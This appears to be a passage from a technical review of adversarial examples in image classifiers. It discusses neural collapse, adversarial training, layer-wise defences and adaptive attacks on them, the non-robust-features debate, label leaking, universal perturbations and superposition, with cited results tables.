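Σ *p*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ − *w*ᵧ), summed over the wrong classes *j*

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of class *j* and *w*ⱼ holds the last layer's weights for it. Each wrong class pulls the features towards itself in proportion to its probability. Whichever class gets ahead pulls harder at the next step, so one class soon dominates. In a collapsed network the weights line up with the class means, so this pull runs along the straight line from the old class mean to the new one. The attack can only move the features by changing pixels, however, so it may not be able to follow that line exactly.

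#### How far along the line?

The angles of the averages are weak evidence of where individual pictures end up. In the triangle, suppose an attack moves equal numbers of pictures from A and C towards B and stops each one after a fraction *s* of the distance. The sideways errors of the two groups cancel, so their average points exactly at B for every *s* in the table.

| Where the attack stops | Length of the average | Distance of each picture from the average | Angle between each picture and B |
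|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary (*s* = 0.51) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 58° |
| At the new class mean (*s* = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| Half as far again (*s* = 1.5) | 1.75 | 0.43 | 14° |

The targeted experiment avoids this problem. Su and colleagues moved every picture of class 1 towards class 2, those of class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class moved towards the first. Each target then receives pictures from only one class, so errors from opposite sides cannot cancel. All the attacks succeeded, and the averages still pointed almost exactly at the clean means of the target classes. This is much better evidence that PGD moves pictures well past the boundary.

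Even so, the attacked pictures did not fully collapse onto the target's mean. The averages had equal angles between them but unequal lengths, and the pictures within each group stayed spread out. The paper's introduction describes the attacked pictures as "almost exactly" at the target's corner of the simplex, which is true of their average direction but not of their individual positions.

### Would FGSM or Carlini-Wagner examples look the same?

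Su and colleagues used only PGD, and no one seems to have published the same measurements for FGSM or Carlini-Wagner examples. Their result may therefore not hold for every gradient-based attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops where two logits are almost equal. In a collapsed network with ten classes, the point halfway between two class means is about 48° from each. If the attack moves features along the line between them, a targeted version should leave averages roughly 48° from the target's mean, whereas PGD left them close to 0°. Under an untargeted attack, the sideways errors could cancel and make the averages look well aligned, but the averages should be short and the individual examples should be widely spread around them. In Steinberg and Munro's plots, far fewer Carlini-Wagner examples than BIM examples had a clean neighbour of the predicted class, which is broadly consistent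 with this.

The effect of FGSM is harder to predict because its single step may stop short of the boundary for some images and go well past it for others. A group with the same predicted label could therefore include both barely changed and heavily changed features.

A useful replication would therefore report the lengths of the averages and the spread around them, as well as the angles. It would also use fixed targets, so that each group comes from one original class.

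### After adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the result. Su and colleagues trained the same networks on PGD examples until the networks labelled every training picture correctly, both clean and attacked. The features of the clean and attacked pictures approached the same simplex, but those of the attacked pictures were more spread out around its corners.

The angle between the two sets of class means grew and then shrank during training. Early on, the network was hardly more accurate on clean pictures than on attacked ones, and attacks could not yet move pictures from one cluster to another. As clean clusters formed, attacks began to succeed and the angle grew. Later the network learned to resist the attacks, and the angle fell almost to zero. Training with larger budgets also preserved more of the structure under an attack at 8/255.

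This result is not very surprising, because an adversarially trained network is trained on attacked pictures, and collapse is known to occur on training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks don't collapse in the same way on test pictures. Su and colleagues confirmed this and found that test pictures collapse even less after robust training. When grouped by true label, the attacked test pictures no longer formed a simplex, which Su and colleagues attribute to the network classifying less than 40% of them correctly.

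#### Robust without collapse

TRADES, another form of adversarial training, also drove the training loss towards zero, but the networks did not show neural collapse. Their NC measures were about ten times as large as after ordinary adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and their class means did not approach a simplex.

Su and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that the two losses favour different outputs once every label is correct. Ordinary adversarial training keeps lowering its loss by increasing the network's confidence in the true class. TRADES does this only for clean images, and its other term penalises any difference between the clean and attacked outputs. Larger logits tend to magnify such differences, so that term works against the growing confidence that normally accompanies collapse.

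#### A smaller simplex

Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, add that adversarial training shrinks the simplex, and more so as the training budget grows. They report this for a wide range of models and datasets and support it with a theoretical analysis.

Angles don't depend on length, so measuring them can't detect the shrinkage. The formula that Su and colleagues print for NC2 takes the standard deviation of the lengths without dividing by their average, so shrinking an irregular simplex makes it look more regular.

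The shrinkage fits the idea that robust networks are less steep. If the class means move closer together while the images stay as far apart in pixel space, the features change less, on average, for the same change in the image. Larger weights in the last layer could offset this, so a smaller simplex does not guarantee a more robust network.

### Does collapse protect a network?

The original work on neural collapse claimed that it brings better robustness, among other benefits. Intuitively, tight groups that lie far apart leave a lot of room between each group and the nearest boundary. But that room is measured in feature space, while the limit on an attack is measured in pixel space. If a network's features change steeply with its input, a tiny change in the pixels can move an image from one corner of the simplex to another.

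Su and colleagues' results count against the claim because they show that collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Their ordinary networks had collapsed almost completely on clean training pictures but had 0% accuracy on attacked ones, while TRADES networks were robust without collapsing. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a training method based on collapse, draws the same conclusion from their work and treats robustness as something to measure separately.

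Other recent papers still try to gain robustness by shaping the features, although they disagree about the best shape:

- *3D-ANC* (2025) encourages equal angles between classes, as in a simplex, to protect networks that recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds.
- Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network layer by layer to make each class more compact inside it.
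- *CCAR* (2026) argues against the simplex because it spreads information about every class over all the feature dimensions. Its method gives the features a block structure instead, with regions of almost no activity between the blocks that are meant to absorb perturbations.

These methods may help, but their success would not show that collapse itself protects a network. Each one changes how the network is trained, which probably also changes how steeply its features respond to pixels. To separate the effect of collapse from the effect of steepness, a study would have to compare networks whose features respond equally steeply to pixels but whose classes are arranged differently.

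Reported gains in robustness also need strong tests. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

### Class centres in the early layers

Su and colleagues computed the average features of each class at every layer of ordinary networks, using clean training pictures, and gave each attacked picture the label of the nearest average. Surprisingly, this nearest-centre classifier was right about 40% of the time in the early layers, on both training and test pictures, even though the network itself misclassified every attacked training picture. The classifier's accuracy fell quickly in the later layers.

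Features in the early layers are much less collapsed by class than those at the end of the network, and the attack barely changed them. By the NC measures, clean and attacked pictures were indistinguishable in these layers, which matches the overlap Valentim and colleagues saw in their t-SNE plots. A nearest-centre classifier should therefore have about the same accuracy on both. The 40% is probably what such a simple classifier can achieve with early features, rather than what remained of a higher accuracy after the attack.

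The early centres of ordinary networks even did better on attacked pictures than those of adversarially trained networks. Su and colleagues note that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The attacker computed a separate set of examples for each network, and an attack on a robust network may have to make changes that affect earlier layers.

#### Turning the centres into a defence

Sun, Wang and colleagues built a defence on the same idea in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025). The defence uses cosine similarity to compare a picture's features with the class centres at several layers. A clean picture should stay close to one class throughout, whereas an attacked one starts near its true class and ends near another. If the highest overall similarity to any class is below 0.6855, the defence treats the picture as attacked and labels it by a vote across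 three middle layers. Otherwise it uses the network's normal output.

They tested this on two CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 steps of APGD at ε = 8/255. One was a ResNet-20 in which several of the last layers had collapsed, and the other was a standard ResNet-18 without much clustering.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
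| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-20 | Class centres | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Class centres | 80.01% | 46.1% |

The defence worked about as well on the standard network as on the more collapsed one, so its success doesn't depend on unusually tight classes. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that earlier work overlooked.

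The comparison with adversarial training is unfair, however, because the attack targeted only the network's final output. That output is the adversarially trained network's whole defence, but the class-centre method makes its decision in a part that the attack did not target. Sun and colleagues also chose the middle layers by their accuracy on attacked pictures, apparently the same test pictures they used for the final result. The method therefore relied on some knowledge of the attack, although they write that it needs none.

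#### Attacks aimed at the inner layers

An attacker can target an inner layer as easily as the output. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a small linear classifier on each of many layers of a ResNet-152 and attacked different layers. Attacks on the final output raised the probability of the target class only in the very last layers, as Su and colleagues' results would suggest. But attacks on early or middle layers fooled the layers they targeted. The early layers are therefore not robust in themselves, and they resist attacks on the final output because those attacks are not optimized to change them.

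Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that an attack on one group of layers (early, middle or late) mostly failed to fool the other two. They therefore proposed a defence that combines the predictions of many layers, in the hope that a small perturbation can't fool them all. The defence also adds noise and feeds the network several copies of the picture at different resolutions. It combines the layers by rescaling their scores and taking a high score, but not the highest, for each class, so that no single layer can decide the result.

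In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defence with attacks designed for it. They found that its rule for combining layers masked the gradient, so they computed perturbations against a version that averages the layers and applied them to the real defence. They then averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise, because a single draw gives an unreliable direction. The table shows the defence's accuracy after each change, on 100 test images with ε = 8/255.

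| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the averaged layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A perturbation within the usual budget can therefore fool many layers together, even though an attack on one group of layers leaves the others mostly intact. AutoAttack missed most of this vulnerability. (Attacks need checking too. An earlier version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations well beyond the budget, which Fort discovered, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.)

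Zhang and colleagues attacked trained linear classifiers rather than class centres, so their result does not directly measure the defence that Sun and colleagues proposed. But a nearest-centre classifier gives an attacker an obvious target. If *h* is the feature vector at one layer, μᵧ the centre of the true class and μₜ that of a wrong one, the attacker can run PGD to lower

‖*h*(*x*′) − μₜ‖² − ‖*h*(*x*′) − μᵧ‖²

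The classifier ranks the wrong class above the true one when this difference is negative. To attack a vote among three layers, the attacker can add up the differences for all three and include a term that keeps the similarity above the detection threshold. These steps are all deterministic and have ordinary gradients. Neither Su and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report such an attack, so their figures of 40% to 46% apply only to an attacker who ignores the inner layers.

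## Class information carried by the perturbation

PGD moves a picture's features towards a particular wrong class, although the perturbation usually looks like noise to a person. The perturbation may only exploit accidents in one network's weights, or it may contain faint patterns associated with the new class in ordinary pictures. Training a second network on the attacked pictures can help distinguish these possibilities, because the second network would learn nothing about clean pictures from accidents in the first network's weights.

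### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean pictures.
2. Choose a target label for each training picture and run 100 steps of PGD towards it. The L2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.
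3. Relabel each attacked picture with its target, so that a cat attacked towards "dog" now has the label "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on clean pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures. Random targets are drawn separately for each picture, while the fixed target for each class is the next class in a list, so all airplanes are labeled "automobile" and all automobiles are labeled "bird".

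| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations taught the new networks a good deal about clean pictures.

#### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, the attack can slightly strengthen visible traits of the target class. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trait that measures 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attack can change by 0.1. The random labels are at first unrelated to the trait, but the attack adds 0.1 if the target is "cat" and subtracts 0.1 if it is "dog", which makes the trait a weak but correct clue to the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes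 at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets to such visible traits.

Relabelling every image in a class with the same wrong label removes this loophole. A cat relabelled "dog" still measures 0.9 on the trait, so a network that learns from the trait will associate it with the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible content would call every clean airplane an automobile and score 0%. The CIFAR-10 network instead gave the true label to 43.7% of clean pictures and the shifted label to 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see.

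Ilyas and colleagues also generated the attacked pictures by attacking an adversarially trained network, which mostly resists changes of this size. With fixed targets, the new network then labeled 5.8% of clean pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. Wrong labels alone therefore don't produce the effect.

### Predictive but fragile cues

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to "non-robust features". They use "feature" to mean any number computed from a picture, not the last-layer vector, so "cue" is a less confusing word. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a cue *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the allowed perturbation δ that makes *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) lowest for each picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will also learn cues that are useful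 but not robust.

Such cues let a network learn from wrong labels, as a small example shows. Suppose a visible cue averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint texture averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the cues are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier gives the visible cue a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time.

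An attack with an L2 budget of 0.2 changes almost only the texture. The average cat moves from (1, 0.1) to about (1, −0.1) and gets the label "dog", while the average dog moves to about (−1, 0.1) and gets the label "cat". A new classifier trained on these animals learns weights of about −1 for the visible cue and 40 for the texture. The visible cue now counts toward the wrong class, but the texture outweighs it, and the classifier labels about 91% of clean animals correctly.

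Suppose the attack had instead changed a third number that is always zero in clean pictures but that the first classifier happens to respond to. The new classifier would learn to rely on this number, which doesn't help on clean pictures. It would also learn both real cues backwards, so it would label most clean pictures of cats as dogs.

This second case also answers an objection to the definition of useful, non-robust features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh shows that combining a useful, robust cue with a useless, fragile number produces a feature that meets the definition. But an attack would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked pictures would fail on clean ones, as in the example. Ilyas and colleagues' networks did not fail, so their experiment supports a stronger claim than that the features meet their definition.

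#### Evidence from a filtered training set

If fragile cues cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a new version of CIFAR-10. For each original picture, they took a randomly chosen picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-layer features as the original. They then gave the result the original's label. Ordinary training on the new set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean pictures and 48.2% under an L2 attack of size 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original pictures.

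The filtered pictures contain what a robust network had already learned, so this method still depends on adversarial training. The experiment does show that the same training method can produce a fragile or a fairly robust network depending on the data. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the pictures.

Fragile cues would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

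### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't appear to contain such cues. The attack uses the network under attack and ten others with the same architecture but different random starting weights. At each PGD step, it lowers the sum of two losses:

- the attacked network's loss on the target label
- the ten other networks' average loss on the true label

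The first term favours any change that fools the attacked network. The second penalises changes that would also fool the others, which should exclude cues that all the networks share.

The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5. A "new network" is one that was not used to make the examples. The last two columns give results from repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. They show how often the resulting network gives clean images their true label and how often it gives them the shifted one.

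| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool the attacked network almost as often as PGD's, but they hardly transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns to predict the shifted labels from the images' visible content. Whether a perturbation carries class information therefore depends on the attack, even when the network and perturbation budget are the same.

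Nakkiran also shows that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile cues. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 pictures until it fitted the wrong labels as well. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test picture, although the network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran suggests that fitting the wrong labels forces the network's output to change steeply with its input.

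#### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues, who include the original group, accept these results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful cues, not that all do, so repairing other faults in a network won't eliminate adversarial examples. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

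In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also make a less secure argument, that if PGD merely leaked a few faint cues, networks trained with fixed targets would still mostly learn the visible content. Their own network did not, and neither did Nakkiran's with L2 PGD. But with L-infinity PGD, Nakkiran's network relied more on the visible content, giving the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7%. Fragile cues therefore did not dominate in every version of the experiment, although the perturbations still carried useful information, since 23.7% is far above the 2.5% for Nakkiran's attack.

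*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that directly use fragile cues from those that instead exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights, and calls only the second kind "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile cues should be called features at all, and examines them under other kinds of training, such as self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels.

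#### A geometric alternative

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment without reference to cues. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes a short distance *r* below the cats and the same distance above the dogs. The attack lowers the cats and raises the dogs by 2*r*. The new network is trained with the lowered cats labelled as dogs and the raised dogs labelled as cats, so it puts its boundary *r* above the lowered cats and *r* below the raised dogs. That is where the first boundary was, so the new network labels clean pictures correctly.

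Shamir and colleagues say that this need not contradict the account based on cues. But Nakkiran's examples are a problem for the model. They also cross the first network's boundary, yet a new network trained on them does not recover it. The model would need to explain why the direction of the crossing matters.

#### Theory

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of the two-cue example, in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, which is L2, and the classifier's, which depends on how much each cue varies in the data. A change of 0.1 in the texture is small in L2 distance but equals two of the texture's standard deviations. Adversarial training brings the classifier's measure closer to L2, so the classifier relies less on the texture.

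Results from such simple models may not apply to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a two-class Gaussian problem even when an arbitrarily strong attack has left almost all its training data mislabelled. It also reports that this result does not hold on CIFAR-10 and warns against drawing general conclusions from simple data.

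### Label leaking

A perturbation can also reveal the true label because of how the attack constructs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports this effect in Inception v3 networks trained on a mixture of clean and single-step adversarial ImageNet images. The table shows accuracy when training and testing use the same attack. Step-LL, the targeted version of FGSM, does not use the true label.

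| Attack | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

A network trained on FGSM examples was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, and the network can learn to recognise the perturbation. In logistic regression, for example, every picture of a class receives the same pattern, so the pattern alone identifies the class.

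The effect disappeared in their tests when the attack was iterative or did not use the true label. They recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's predicted label for testing, and aiming at a random class or the least likely one for training. Training on FGSM with predicted labels barely helped. Accuracy under ordinary FGSM at 2/255 was 43.2%, compared with 40.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

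*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels. A network can't recover a label that the attack never used, so something else must contribute in that case. The paper points to slightly negative correlations between gradients at small budgets, which would make the attack lower the loss instead of raising it. This is gradient masking, as in the earlier example of FGSM on a single pixel. Both label recovery and gradient masking may occur in networks trained on single-step examples.

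Label leaking can't explain the result of the relabelling experiment, because the new network is tested on clean pictures, which contain no perturbation. Label leaking does show why testing on clean pictures is essential, because a network might do very well on new attacked pictures just by recognising the attack's pattern.

### Perturbations shared across pictures and networks

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, describes a single, barely visible pattern that changes a network's label for most natural pictures when added to them. This would be unexpected if perturbations exploited a separate accident near each picture. The same pattern also works on networks with other architectures. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, patterns no larger than 4% of the picture's norm changed the label of about 80%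 or more of pictures. Around 2,000 training pictures were enough to find a pattern that worked on at least half.

A universal perturbation shows that a network is sensitive to the same direction around many pictures, but not that the direction helps it classify clean ones. In work cited by Ilyas and colleagues, Saumya Jetley, Nicholas Lord and Philip Torr found that the patterns a network needs for ordinary classification include some that look meaningless to people and can cause errors.

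#### How many directions transfer?

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, counts the perpendicular directions that work on a given picture. Suppose the loss is linear near the picture, with gradient *g*, and a step of L2 length ε must raise it by at least γ. A step straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖₂. Splitting the gradient evenly among *k* perpendicular steps gives each a rise of ε‖*g*‖₂/√*k*, so the largest possible *k* is about ε²‖*g*‖₂²/γ². If the full step raises the loss by five times the required amount, there are 25 such directions. (The paper's informal summary has the number growing with γ, which is the wrong way round.)

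Tramèr and colleagues tested which adversarial directions also fooled a second network, and estimated that the shared directions span about 25 dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these directions correspond to fragile cues that both networks use. The number of shared dimensions alone can't confirm this, because two networks with similar gradients would share many directions whatever those gradients reflected.

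Random directions provide a useful baseline. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to random subspaces with *k* of the *n* input dimensions. With an L2 budget of ε, success depended almost entirely on ε√(*k*/*n*), consistent with the earlier estimate for attacks restricted to the manifold. An attack confined to 25 random dimensions of CIFAR-10's 3,072 would therefore need about 11 times the budget of an unrestricted attack.

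Well-chosen subspaces can do much better. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves results about subspaces built from the main directions along which gradients vary between pictures. If a few directions account for much of the gradient at most pictures, an attacker can restrict the perturbation to those directions. Universal perturbations can be understood as an extreme case, in which one direction works for most pictures.

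### Interference between overlapping concepts

Researchers have recently looked for the source of these shared directions inside the network. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, activating one concept slightly activates others. This interference is usually small for natural images because each contains few concepts.

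Suppose a target concept overlaps with 100 others, with a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 for each. An attack that changes each of the 100 by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only 0.05. The linear explanation relies on the same arithmetic, applied to pixels instead of concepts.

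Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks can learn to ignore small false activations, but only while the total interference stays limited. An attacker can exceed that limit at one layer, and the false activations then become inputs to the next. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Gorton and Lewis's estimate of concepts per dimension correlated at about 0.99 with vulnerability and fell under adversarial training. This correlation could also arise if training changed both quantities for some other reason.

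Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap directly. In their artificial task, a network receives amounts of evidence for several classes and must identify the class with the most, so the true answer is known even after an attack. The network is linear and passes the evidence through a narrow middle layer. When this layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and robustness fell as the number of classes per dimension rose.

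PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best ones predicted from the overlaps. This agreement is weak evidence in a linear network, because the gradient PGD follows is built from those same directions. The transfer results are more informative. When the types of evidence occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of which types occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

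Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the logits. They measured how strongly each perturbation pushed towards each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps between the class directions would predict. In one example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured values was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

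The first figure is probably due in part to the layer's size, since an attack on a two-dimensional layer has few possible directions. That layer also reduced clean accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the wider one. Stevinson and colleagues also tested networks without a narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

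Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Neural collapse supports that caution. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the angle between every pair of class directions is the same, so moving from one class to another does not change the scores of the other eight. Yet Su and colleagues' nearly collapsed networks lost all their accuracy under PGD. Overlapping concepts in earlier layers might be responsible, but the vision-transformer experiments measured overlap between class directions in the final layer. Testing this idea requires first identifying the concepts in earlier layers, for which Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results.
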